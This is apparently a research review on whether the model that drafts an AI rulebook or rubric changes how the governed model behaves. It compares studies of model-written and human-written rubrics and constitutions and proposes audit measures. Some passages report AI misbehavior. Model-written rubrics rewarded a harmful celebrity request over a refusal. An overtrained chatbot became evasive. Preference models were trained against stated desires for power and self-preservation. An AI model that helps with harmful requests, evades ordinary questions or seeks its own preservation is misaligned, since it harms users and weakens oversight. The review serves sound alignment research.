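A rulebook doesn't benefit from this averaging. A developer who drafts it once and applies it to every conversation keeps whatever that draft happened to include. Comparing one rulebook from each of two models has the same weakness, even if the researcher tests many conversations, because each model wrote only one draft.

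The ratio of four comes from one author and one kind of task, and Gerek and colleagues didn't systematically compare other authors. Their results don't show whether Claude's rubrics differ more from another model's than from each other.

### What models leave out and add

Comparisons with human-written rubrics show much larger gaps. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. It selected pairs that could easily mislead a judge, for example because the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Expert annotators then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses.

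Both Gemini and human evaluators used each kind of rubric to choose between the two responses in each of 100 randomly sampled pairs. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Who judged | Accuracy with Gemini's rubrics | Accuracy with human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 54% | 83% |
| Human evaluators | 61% | 92% |

Human evaluators did nearly as poorly as Gemini when they used Gemini's rubrics, which rules out the explanation that Gemini wrote good rubrics but applied them badly. People beat Gemini by 7 to 9 points with either kind of rubric, but changing the rubric made a difference of about 30 points.

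Zhang and colleagues also had seven models each write rubrics and judge all the pairs with them. Accuracy ranged from 47% for GPT-4o-mini to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because each model used its own rubrics, these differences could come from the rubrics or from the judging. But the models' rubrics shared a weakness, since every model was 22 to 28 points more accurate with the human-written rubrics, a larger difference than the one between the best and worst models.

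The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to ordinary cases, because the researchers picked pairs that fool judges. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini was right only 40% of the time, worse than guessing. The human rubrics also got more care. Two annotators independently drafted each one, a senior reviewer merged the drafts, and the team tested some on other responses. But extra attempts didn't help the models. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four rubrics per instruction and 46.8% with 32.

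To see what was wrong with the models' rubrics, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics reproduced between 26 and 54% of the human criteria, and the most successful method started from general criteria that people had written. Between 54 and 76% of the models' criteria matched none of the human ones. The researchers call these "hallucinations", which seems too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible without being among the few that an annotator considered essential.

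In a separate rating, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 17.9% of the models' criteria irrelevant or invented, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. It also rated 12.8% of the models' criteria as extremely rigid, for example because they demanded exact wording or formatting, compared with 7.7% of the human ones. Most of the models' criteria had neither fault.

Gerek and colleagues found a similar rigidity in Claude's rubrics for code, even though they had told Claude to accept any valid approach. Successful repairs scored 0.87 on average when they resembled the project's official solution and 0.78 when they didn't. Some of Claude's criteria evidently described a particular fix instead of what any fix had to achieve.

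Examples from RubricBench show how this can reverse a verdict. In one, a user wanted a program to convert every database query from one language to another. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge that covering all cases was unrealistic and to define a smaller set. The model's rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned, and it favored a response that falsely claimed to cover all cases.

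Another user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate and avoid guessing. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% beat one that asked. The human verdict is more debatable here, because some users would rather have a rough figure with its assumption stated than a question. The disagreement is partly about values, specifically how to balance caution about unknown facts against immediate help.

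The safety results are the most surprising, because developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. With model-written rubrics, judges chose the right response in 25 to 39% of the safety pairs, compared with 89 to 95% with human-written ones. In one case, a user requested a fetishistic description of a real celebrity. The human-written rubric called for a refusal, while the model-written one called for the details the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often lack the "safety awareness" to propose refusals themselves.

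The brief could be a simpler explanation for at least some of these failures. One of the published prompts describes the rubric writer as an expert in "instruction-following" and requests a checklist for whether a response "strictly and accurately follows all directives". A model that complied would list the requested details and might leave out refusal. The same prompt could explain why a rubric treated "all cases" as a requirement instead of a mistake. Researchers could separate the brief's effect from that of the models' defaults by adding a line saying that a response should decline or question some requests. Whatever the cause, safety training evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will write cautious rules.

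### Testing whether two rubrics measure the same thing

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compares two rubrics by editing a response to satisfy one and checking whether its score on the other changes. Similar wording doesn't reliably show whether two criteria reward the same responses. Comparing scores without editing the response can also mislead, because a good response often satisfies both rubrics for unrelated reasons.

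Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. A model-written rubric requires advice on when to call a doctor, and an expert's rubric requires a dose based on the child's weight. Adding the advice about the doctor to a response would raise its score on the model's rubric but not on the expert's, because the two rubrics measure different things.

The full test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, and a judge scores the answer on both rubrics.
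2. The model edits its answer as little as possible so that it passes every criterion in one rubric.
3. The judge scores the edited answer on the other rubric.
4. The researchers calculate how much of the possible improvement occurred:

gain = (criteria passed after the edit − criteria passed before) / criteria failed before

If an answer fails four of an expert's criteria and the edited version fails three, the gain is 25%. The researchers also run the test in reverse, editing the answer to fail every criterion in one rubric and measuring the loss on the other.

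The test covered 105 HealthBench questions, with answers by GPT-5.6-Terra and rubrics by three models. Editing the answers to satisfy Claude Opus 5's rubrics produced an 11% gain on the expert rubrics. The gain from Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics was about zero, and the difference between the two models was larger than chance would explain. The gain from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics fell in between and wasn't clearly different from either. All three models had scored in the middle range on the more common measures, which are based on similar wording and correlated scores, with few clear differences between them.

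Making answers worse had a much larger effect. When edits made answers fail a model's rubric, the answers also failed 55 to 70% of the expert criteria they had previously passed. When edits made answers fail the expert rubric instead, they failed 40 to 65% of the model's criteria they had previously passed. DeepSeek's rubrics were the most sensitive to this damage, so which model wrote the best rubrics depended on their purpose. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that on this task, model-written rubrics are more useful for detecting worse answers than for guiding improvements.

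Part of this asymmetry probably comes from the editing. To fail every criterion in a model's rubric, GPT-5.6-Terra cut its answers to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer cut that much will do badly on almost any rubric. But the asymmetry also appeared when the model edited for one criterion at a time, which shortened answers by only 8%. Edits that made an answer pass a criterion it had failed improved it on at least one expert criterion in 13 to 18% of cases, while edits that made an answer fail a criterion it had passed made it worse on at least one expert criterion in 43 to 53% of cases.

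The researchers suggest that rubrics overlap more on the criteria an answer already passes. GPT-5.6-Terra had probably already included the points that come easily to a language model, and a model writing a rubric would think of the same ones. The rubrics would then overlap on these obvious points and differ on what the answer lacked. If so, training a model on model-written rubrics may bring little improvement in the areas where models tend to overlook something.

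Skalnes and colleagues compared each model's rubrics with the experts' but not with other models'. The same edits would work for comparing two model-written rubrics, or two rulebooks drafted from one principle, and would show whether a difference in wording changes which answers pass.

### From quality to values

Researchers can test a rubric for code or images against external evidence, such as software tests or records of what people preferred, but they have no such check for a rubric based on a principle like "respect people's right to make their own choices." Two models might write different rubrics for that principle without either being less accurate. A researcher could measure the difference but would need to make a value judgment to call it an error.

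Human-written rubrics are also a less settled standard for values than for technical tasks. The nine RubricBench annotators were practitioners and doctoral students in computer science or related fields. They are well placed to decide what a database program must do, but they have no special authority on what a believer with diabetes should be told about fasting. If a model's rubric on fasting differs from theirs, the difference might reflect the annotators' outlook as much as the model's defaults.

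The finding about run-to-run variation is more likely to apply to rules drafted from broad principles. A reported fault and the surrounding code constrain an author far more than a broad principle does, yet Claude's rubrics still varied enough to change the ranking of the repairs in most tasks. Rules drafted from a principle could well vary more, unless the model reuses the same stock themes each time.

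Models that leave unstated requirements out of their rubrics probably leave out some values too, since many values go without saying. A user who asks for help with a eulogy won't say that it should spare the family's feelings, and a model that turns requests into literal checklists might omit this. The interest-rate and celebrity examples involve honesty and harm, but each is a single case chosen to illustrate a failure.

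HealthBench's criteria come closest to rules about values because they cover communication and emergency referrals as well as medical facts. Skalnes and colleagues pooled all the criteria, so their results don't show whether model-written criteria require more referrals than expert-written ones. Sorting both sets by subject would answer that and directly test whether models write their own caution into the rules.

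## Whether different rulebooks produce different behavior

Rubrics written by different models can rank the same answers differently, and the six models that drafted constitutions for AI agents emphasized very different themes. Neither result shows that someone talking to a finished chatbot would notice which model had written its rules. A difference between two rulebooks is *material* if a model would decide some cases differently depending on which one it was trained on or given in its prompt. By this test, two rulebooks that share almost no phrases could be equivalent, and changing a single word could matter a great deal.

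### A constitution from the public

An early test compared a constitution from the public with one from a developer. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults how an AI chatbot should behave. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the results into a constitution by hand:

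1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that a constitution can't meet, such as reporting crimes. This left 275 statements.
2. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the probability that a member of one group agreed with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group.
3. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723.
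4. Three people merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Multiplying the two probabilities favors statements that both groups support. A statement supported by 95% of one group and half of the other scores 0.475 and drops out. Merging similar statements also affects the outcome. This kind of training picks principles at random, so an idea that appears twice counts twice. Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers tried to include each public idea only once.

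Anthropic (2023) published the final public list of 75 principles. Huang and colleagues estimated that about half of the list's concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encouraged good qualities, while Anthropic's constitution focused more on discouraging bad ones.

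The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed. The two models scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and grade-school math. Human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the raters preferred the model trained on Anthropic's constitution by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

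The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Neither constitution moved its model toward liberals or conservatives. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of every political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

Some answers differed in substance. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. Other answers differed mostly in tone. When asked whether to legalize murder, neither model supported the idea, but the public model argued against it and the other declined to discuss it. Two of the researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how often users would see such differences.

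Replacing about half of the ideas in a constitution therefore had fairly modest effects on these tests. Even the bias result, with nine improvements out of nine, is less certain than it looks, because all nine come from the same pair of models. Training several models on each constitution would have shown how much the scores vary by chance. On the other hand, the researchers trained both models on the same harmful prompts, and they acknowledge that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have been better. A principle about accessibility can't have much effect if the training conversations rarely involve it.

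### From one principle to 300 lines

A developer could also skip the details and give the model a single broad principle. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested nine versions of the principle that the model should do what is best for humanity. One version read, "Which of these responses indicates a preference for avoiding any harm to humanity?" The paper compared these with 20 targeted principles, four for each of five traits. Three of the traits were stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, and the other two were risk-seeking and insistence on having its own identity.

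A language model used the principles to choose between pairs of responses, and the researchers trained preference models on those choices. The cleanest comparison used the same questions and responses and changed only the principles. The preference model based on the general principle nearly matched the targeted one on some traits and was slightly worse overall. It did worst on self-identity, preferring the intended answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait is less connected to the good of humanity. On more conventional tests of harmlessness, the general principle did better than the targeted ones.

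For the five traits, the general principle worked well only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. A chatbot trained with that preference model and with human judgments of helpfulness was nearly as helpful and harmless as one trained on a conventional constitution. Without the helpfulness data, the chatbot became evasive. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it recommended "trusted human expertise", though none of the nine principles mentions experts. The evasiveness, which the researchers attribute to overtraining, shows that a model can develop a habit under a principle that doesn't call for it.

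Kundu and colleagues warn that a very short constitution "offloads important normative questions to an opaque AI model". The model then has to fill the gaps each time it applies the constitution.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* takes the opposite approach. This 2026 paper describes rule documents for classifying conversations, one for each category of harm or misuse. The document on harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Each rule is meant to settle a borderline case that would otherwise depend on the reader's assumptions. If this works, the outcome depends on the drafter's assumptions instead. A drafting model's defaults should therefore affect behavior most when the rulebook is detailed and the applying model follows it closely.

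### Three ethical codes for medical questions

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, tested constitutions placed in a model's prompt. Ten open models answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 general questions on medical ethics under four conditions: no constitution, the American Medical Association's principles for physicians, World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI in health care, and a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm".

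The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on 12 criteria, three for each of the four standard principles of medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's choices), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice (treating people fairly). The combined scores correlated with human ratings at 0.76, close to the 0.79 between human raters.

One of the ten models, Llama-3-8B, behaved very differently from the rest. The table shows the average change for the other nine on the clinical dilemmas, compared with having no constitution.

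| Constitution | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| WHO | +0.13 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.21 |
| "First, do no harm" | −0.05 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The score changes fit the content of the documents. The WHO guidance stresses autonomy and fair access to care, and the scores for those rose the most. The safety prompt slightly improved the score for avoiding harm and slightly reduced the one for autonomy. The beneficence score hardly changed, but it had little room to rise, since the ten models already averaged 1.89 out of 2 without a constitution.

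It's less clear that the models' decisions changed. One of the criteria for justice is whether an answer "attends to vulnerable groups", and an answer that only touches on this earns partial credit. A model that has just read about fair access could add a sentence on patients who can't afford treatment and still recommend the same treatment. Researchers could check for this by recording each answer's recommendation separately from the considerations it mentions. Claude also wrote the 400 dilemmas, which the researchers then reviewed, so a drafting model's habits may have affected which conflicts the test covers.

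With the WHO guidance, Llama-3-8B's overall score on the dilemmas fell from 1.57 to 1.25, and it scored lower on all four principles. The same guidance slightly raised its overall score on the more general questions. A model that had adopted the WHO's priorities should have gained on at least autonomy or justice, so the drop on the dilemmas looks more like a failure to handle the prompt than a change of values. A developer who compares rulebooks using only one model to apply them could easily mistake such a failure for a flaw in the rulebook.

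### Training on four ethical theories

Prompts are easy to change, but developers also train constitutions into models. For *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (2026), Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained it to be helpful without any safety training. They then trained copies of it under four constitutions with ten articles each:

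- The consequentialist constitution judges actions only by their outcomes.
- The deontological one forbids certain acts, such as torture, whatever the benefits.
- The virtue-based one asks the model to pursue excellence, truth and good judgment.
- The subordinate one tells the model to carry out goals that humans set and not to choose its own.

One larger model, Hermes 3, criticized and rewrote the original model's answers under each constitution. The researchers trained each copy on 500 of these safety answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. They then tested the copies on 240 harmful requests and asked the copies whether they agreed with statements typical of different ethical theories.

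| Constitution | Harmful responses | Agreement with utilitarianism | Agreement with deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 92.1% | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 82% | 13% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 16% | 63% |
| Virtue-based | 4.4% | 59% | 69% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 25% | 30% |

All four constitutions prevented most harmful responses, although the subordinate model still gave at least twice as many of them as any other model. The similar effects are not surprising because, as Del Pinal and colleagues point out, any reasonable ethical theory would reject nearly all of these requests. Under the consequentialist constitution, Hermes objected to a request for ways to ruin a coworker's reputation because doing so would cause distress and make the workplace toxic. A deontologist would also refuse, but for a different reason.

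The models' stated ethics were much further apart. The consequentialist and deontological models differed by 66 percentage points in their agreement with utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism. The subordinate model's figures were low mostly because it hedged. It clearly agreed with only a third of the positions that favor deferring to authority, but it explicitly disagreed with only 5%.

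These answers may exaggerate how differently the models would act. The models' training examples justified refusals in the language of each theory, and some of that language reappeared in the answers. One deontological model, asked about developing virtues, mentioned the "inviolable moral standing of persons". A model can learn to talk like a Kantian without learning to keep a promise when breaking it would do more good. Dilemmas where the theories recommend different actions would have been a better test of whether the models act differently.

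The effect also depended on the training examples. When all 500 safety examples were about illegal acts, the 66-point gap shrank to 15. The virtue-based model was safest after training on varied examples, but the consequentialist one was safest after training only on examples about harassment. So two rulebooks could seem nearly equivalent or very different depending on the cases developers use to teach them.

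### Which principles a trained model follows

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 185 principles individually. They had Llama-3-8B use each principle to choose one response from each pair, and checked whether it picked the one people had preferred. Positively worded principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, matched people's choices more often than negatively worded ones, such as choosing the "least unreliable". The odds of a match were 27% higher, which is a difference of roughly 6 percentage points at the match rates they found.

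The pattern was almost the reverse after training. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B on the 58 principles in an Anthropic constitution and compared its responses with those of the same model without that training. For each principle, a separate copy of Llama-3-8B judged which response fitted the principle better. The trained model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 62% on being cautious with medical advice. It won only 26% on being friendly and 25% on putting humanity first. Eight of the ten principles with its highest win rates were negatively worded, and eight of the ten with its lowest were positively worded.

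Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear, specific rules better than abstract ideals, but the training data may explain their results better. All the training conversations came from a dataset about avoiding harm, which probably taught the model to decline more often, and a refusal rarely seems friendly. Vagueness alone can't explain the results, because a judge that couldn't tell which response was friendlier should have split its votes about evenly. Across all 58 principles, the trained model won 45.5% of comparisons, so by this measure it followed its constitution slightly less well than the model that had never learned it.

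These results appear to conflict with Kundu and colleagues' success with a principle about humanity, perhaps because abstract principles need a capable model and relevant cases to have much effect. Their principle worked well on the five traits only in a model more than 20 times as large, and they generated training questions to suit it.

The researchers also trained a model on only 15 of the 58 principles, which they chose with a statistical method that removes redundant ones. It resisted 68% of attempts to trick it into unsafe answers, compared with 58% for the model trained on all 58, and did about as well on the other tests. Two rulebooks can evidently differ by dozens of rules without a material difference in safety, as long as the remaining rules address the same issues.

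### Which differences last into behavior

Rules against obvious harm seem to produce similar behavior however a constitution phrases or justifies them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) trained models on the same five rules with no reason given, with the reason that the constitution assigned them, or with reasons based on a value, and found little difference in later behavior. The paper notes, however, that Li and colleagues had earlier found that explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

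A difference between rulebooks is more likely to persist in behavior if one of them includes a consideration that the model applying it tends to leave out. The WHO guidance had its largest effect on justice, the principle with the lowest scores beforehand. A model that applies its own rulebook may overlook the same points when writing the rules and when applying them, as with model-written rubrics. A drafter that overlooks different points would therefore be more useful, even if its rulebook were no better overall.

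Specific prohibitions also seem to carry over into a trained model's behavior better than ideals do, at least in small models. From the principle "respect people's right to make their own choices", one drafter might write "do not repeat a warning the person has already heard", and another "be a supportive partner in the person's decisions". The first rule is more likely to change what the model does. Most of the evidence for this comes from C3AI, whose training data was narrow, so it is only a reasonable guess for other subjects.

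Most of these experiments used small or older models. Newer models generally follow long instructions more reliably, so differences between detailed rulebooks should affect their behavior more.

### The experiment that would isolate the drafter

None of these experiments varies only the drafting model. Huang and colleagues compared the public's ideas with Anthropic's, and people did the merging and rewording. Yang and colleagues used existing professional texts, and Del Pinal and colleagues chose ethical theories that contradict each other. Such large differences in content probably affect behavior more than two models' different readings of one principle would. Clifford and colleagues did compare lists of principles written by different models, but they also changed the model that applied each list.

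Del Pinal and colleagues' setup would need only a few changes to test this. Several drafting models would each write at least five rulebooks from the same principle and brief, and people would write some from the same brief. These rulebooks would replace the four constitutions. A single model, such as Hermes, would revise the training answers under every rulebook, because different revisers could interpret the same rules differently. The original model, the training questions and the number of examples would stay the same.

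The test cases would have to be ones that the principle leaves open, such as the person with diabetes who wants to fast, or a user who asks for a blunt opinion on a risky career change. Researchers would record what each trained model does (answers fully, answers with a referral, or refuses) and ignore the ethical vocabulary it uses. Let *D* be the share of cases in which two trained models act differently. Then:

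effect of the drafting model = *D*(rulebooks by different models) − *D*(rulebooks by the same model)

Suppose that models trained on rulebooks by different drafters act differently in 18% of cases, and models trained on two rulebooks by the same drafter do so in 15%. The choice of drafting model would then account for only 3 percentage points. Training two models on the same rulebook would show how much of the 15% comes from chance in training. If those two models acted differently in 5% of cases, the differences between one drafter's rulebooks would account for the other 10 points, more than the choice of drafter does.

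Putting each rulebook in a model's prompt, as Yang and colleagues did, would avoid the training and take less compute. The full version is also feasible with small models. Del Pinal and colleagues report that training their entire set took a few hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

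## Measuring and reducing the drafting model's influence

An organization that commissions a rulebook can run a version of this experiment without training any models. It can have the same model apply each draft, supplied in its prompt, and compare the resulting decisions.

### A test for a single rulebook

1. Fix the principles and the brief, including any worked examples and word limits.
2. Have at least two models write several drafts each, in separate sessions.
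3. Collect cases that the principles leave open. People should write these, since a drafting model may invent cases that suit its own rules.
4. Have one applying model decide every case under every draft, choosing from a fixed set of decisions.
5. Count how often pairs of drafts lead to different decisions.

Two numbers summarize the result. *W* is the chance that two drafts by the same model decide a case differently, so it measures run-to-run variation. *B* is the same chance for two drafts by different models. *B* − *W* estimates the model signature, and it should be close to zero if the choice of drafting model makes no difference.

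For yes-or-no decisions, *B* − *W* has a simple meaning. Suppose that a share *p* of one model's drafts lead to "yes" on a case, and a share *q* of another model's drafts do. Then:

*W* = *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

*B* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

*B* − *W* = (*p* − *q*)²

Because the signature is a squared difference, a value of only 0.04 means that the two rates are 20 percentage points apart, which users might well notice. The organization should therefore look at the rates too. Randomness in the applying model's decisions raises both *W* and *B*, so it can make a signature harder to detect but can't create one. Deciding each case twice under the same draft shows how much of *W* comes from this randomness.

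### The fasting example with numbers

In this invented audit, models X and Y each write five drafts from the principle "respect people's right to make their own choices". The applying model then answers four people who ask about religious fasting. The table shows how many drafts lead it to send the person to a doctor before giving any information.

| Who is asking | X's drafts | Y's drafts | *W* | *B* | *B* − *W* |
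|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person with diabetes | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| A healthy adult fasting for the first time | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| A pregnant woman | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| A person with diabetes whose doctor has already agreed | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | | | 0.375 | 0.44 | 0.065 |

In the first case, X's five drafts form ten pairs. Four of those pairs differ, because one draft disagrees with the other four. The same is true of Y's drafts, so *W* is 0.40. Pairing each draft by X with each draft by Y gives 25 pairs, and 17 of them differ, so *B* is 0.68.

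On average, two drafts by the same model disagree on 37.5% of the cases. Using different models raises this by only 6.5 points, to 44%, so most of the disagreement is run-to-run variation. An organization that had compared only one draft from each model would have seen the 44% disagreement and probably attributed it to differences between the models.

But ten drafts are too few to trust the 6.5 points. The estimate for the pregnant woman is negative, which can only be chance, because a true squared difference can't be negative. If one of X's drafts had gone the other way in the first case, *B* − *W* for that case would have fallen from 0.28 to 0.06, and the average from 0.065 to 0.01. Shuffling the ten drafts between the two models at random would produce a gap at least as wide as 4 to 1 about 21% of the time. With ten drafts from each model and the same proportions, 8 to 2, shuffling would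 produce a gap at least that wide only 2.3% of the time.

Adding cases can't replace adding drafts, because a single sentence about doctors in one draft can decide dozens of cases the same way. Three drafts from each of two models can be divided into two equal groups in only ten ways, so a shuffling test can't produce a p-value below 0.1, even with a thousand cases. Applying ten drafts from each of three models to 100 cases would take 3,000 short decisions, which is little compute by the standards of AI development.

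The result also holds only for the brief the organization used. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a request for metaphors in five ways, most measures of variety within each model rose, while the differences between models changed less. A new brief could therefore change *W* and *B* by different amounts.

### A second comparison, with people

Suppose the audit also records whether the applying model tells the person with diabetes that their religion may excuse them from fasting. If the model never says this under any of the ten drafts, *W* and *B* are both zero, so the audit misses the omission.

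To find this shared skew, the organization needs rulebooks by the people concerned, written from the same brief. Let *P* be the chance that rulebooks by two different people decide a case differently, and *C* the chance that one by a model and one by a person do. Then:

shared skew = *C* − (*B* + *P*)/2

This again estimates a squared difference, but between the average rate for models and the average rate for people. If the applying model mentions the religious exemption under seven of ten rulebooks written by people who keep religious fasts, *P* is 0.47 and *C* is 0.70. The shared skew is then about 0.47, even though comparing the models with each other showed no difference on this case.

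Writing ten rulebooks takes people a long time. It is quicker to have them decide the cases themselves, but a difference could then arise because people judge a single case differently from how they would write a general rule. They should decide the cases before seeing any drafts, to avoid the problem with ValuePrism's checks, in which people judged GPT-4's finished lists. The organization also has to decide who is concerned. Believers with diabetes, their families and their doctors may want different rules, and averaging their answers would hide those differences.

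Simulated people are a poor replacement for real ones. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026) reports that metaphors written by models playing personas were less varied than those from every group of real people. Raising the randomness of the models' word choice brought the variety closer to the human level but made the writing less fluent.

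### How serious is the blind spot?

The best available comparison comes from open-ended chat. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open models, and compared the answers with those of volunteers. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, average similarity was:

- 0.857 between two answers from the same model
- 0.750 between answers from different models
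- 0.657 between answers from different people

The first gap, 0.107, corresponds to *B* − *W*. The second, 0.093, is nearly as large, but comparing only models does not reveal it.

The second gap is also less certain. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers'. Davey and colleagues showed that length doesn't explain why one model's answers are so alike, but they didn't repeat that check for answers from different models. In Basque, people's answers were more alike than the models', perhaps partly because the smallest models wrote incoherent text. More importantly, models' answers could be alike without being skewed. If they all sat in the middle of what people would say, a rulebook would lose minority views without misrepresenting the average.

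Models can resemble each other and still be distinguishable. For each query, *Artificial Hivemind* took the 50 most similar responses from a pool written by 25 models, and found that about eight models had contributed to them. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the number would be one if the models never overlapped, and about 22 if responses were equally similar regardless of which model wrote them. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) had nine models list ideas for 100 queries of the same kind. The models agreed more than chance would predict on 93 of the queries, yet a simple classifier could identify the model from its ideas 88% of the time. A large *B* − *W* therefore doesn't show that the shared skew is small.

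*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, roughly double the baseline or more. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, so an organization that picks the strongest models as drafters may be picking the ones with the most in common.

The blind spot is probably worst for questions of value. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, a subjective matter, two models' scores correlated at 0.356 and two people's at 0.357. But a model and a person correlated at only 0.207, so the models' agreement with each other didn't show that they were as reliable as people.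 On whether an answer met the stated requirements, which a rater can check, a model and a person correlated at 0.418, close to the 0.474 between people. Whether to send a believer to a doctor first is much more like the subjective question. An audit that uses only models is good enough for choosing between drafters, but it is very weak evidence of whether the rulebook suits the people it affects.

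### What each remedy can reduce

| Remedy | Run-to-run variation | Model signature | Shared skew | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combine drafts by one model | Reduces it | Can strengthen it | No effect | More drafting and a way to combine drafts |
| Combine drafts by several models | Reduces it | Reduces it, unless one model does the merging | Little effect | The same, plus access to several models |
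| Start from human-written criteria | Reduces it in part | Reduces it in part | Can reduce it | People's time, and dependence on who they are |
| Build principles from people's reasons | Probably reduces it | Probably reduces it | Can reduce it where people gave relevant reasons | Collecting reasons, and checking how a model rewrites them |
| Record sources and mark disputed rules | No direct effect | Makes it easier to find | Helps only if reviewers include the people concerned | Review time and a longer, less definite text |

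Some easier fixes from earlier sections are less dependable. Naming a culture in the brief works unevenly, and refining principles as in ICAI+ mainly makes them easier to apply consistently. A drafter with less safety training still has its own defaults.

### Combining drafts

Combining drafts by a single model makes the resulting rules more predictable but also more typical of that model, so the choice of model matters more. Suppose that 80% of X's drafts would send the person with diabetes to a doctor first, and 20% of Y's would. A majority vote among five of X's drafts would choose the doctor 94% of the time. Two such votes would give different results 11% of the time, compared with 32% for two single drafts by X. But a vote among five of X's drafts would differ from a vote among five of Y's 89% of the time, compared with 68% for a single draft from each.

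Mixing models avoids this, and some evidence suggests it improves rubrics. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, pooled rubric drafts from models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a model merge them, and trained a small model with the results. Pooling raised the small model's score by 1.2 points on HealthBench and 1.5 on another medical test. They write that merging "explicitly eliminates single-source bias", but they measured medical performance, not bias. They also didn't try merging the same number of drafts by GPT-5.1 alone, so the gain could come from having more drafts.

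Research on code suggests that extra models add little once a single model has been told to vary its work. *DivAlgo* (2026) measured how many distinct approaches models took to programming problems. The best single-model method scored 8.83 on a diversity index, and combining three models raised this to 9.53 at three times the cost. The models also tended to favor the approaches most popular with human programmers, so some of the similarity between models probably reflects common human practice. Combining models might help more with rulebooks, because a broad principle has more readings than a programming problem has reasonable solutions.

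Mixing can't add a consideration that every drafter omits. When Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of their five models, the result was closer to human ratings. They express closeness as an angle, where 0° means a perfect match and 90° means no relation. On the acceptability of language, a typical single model was at 75.4°, the average of all five at 67.6°, and a single person at 64.4°. They estimate that adding more models of the same kind would never bring the angle below 66.5°. This comparison understates the models' shortfall because it sets the average of many models against one person, and averaging several people would also have reduced their angle.

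Merging drafts can also hide disagreements about values. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), a model wrote rubrics in several roles, such as a linguist and an AI researcher. The prompt for merging these rubrics called for removing directly contradictory criteria as "perspective-specific artifacts." This makes sense when two criteria disagree about a fact and one must be wrong. But a contradiction about values may be the most useful thing in the drafts. If one draft requires the model applying the rules to involve the family and another forbids it, deleting both criteria leaves the decision to that model without anyone learning that there was a choice to make.

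### Starting with what people write

People can supply the considerations that all the models leave out. In RubricBench, the method that began with general criteria written by people came closest to experts' criteria. The study of metaphors also supports dividing the work this way, because ideas stayed varied when people wrote them and a model polished the wording, although the style became more uniform. Metaphors don't take a position, though, so that study couldn't show whether polishing distorts one. Models that edited opinion posts often shifted the opinion too, so people should check the model's wording against their own.

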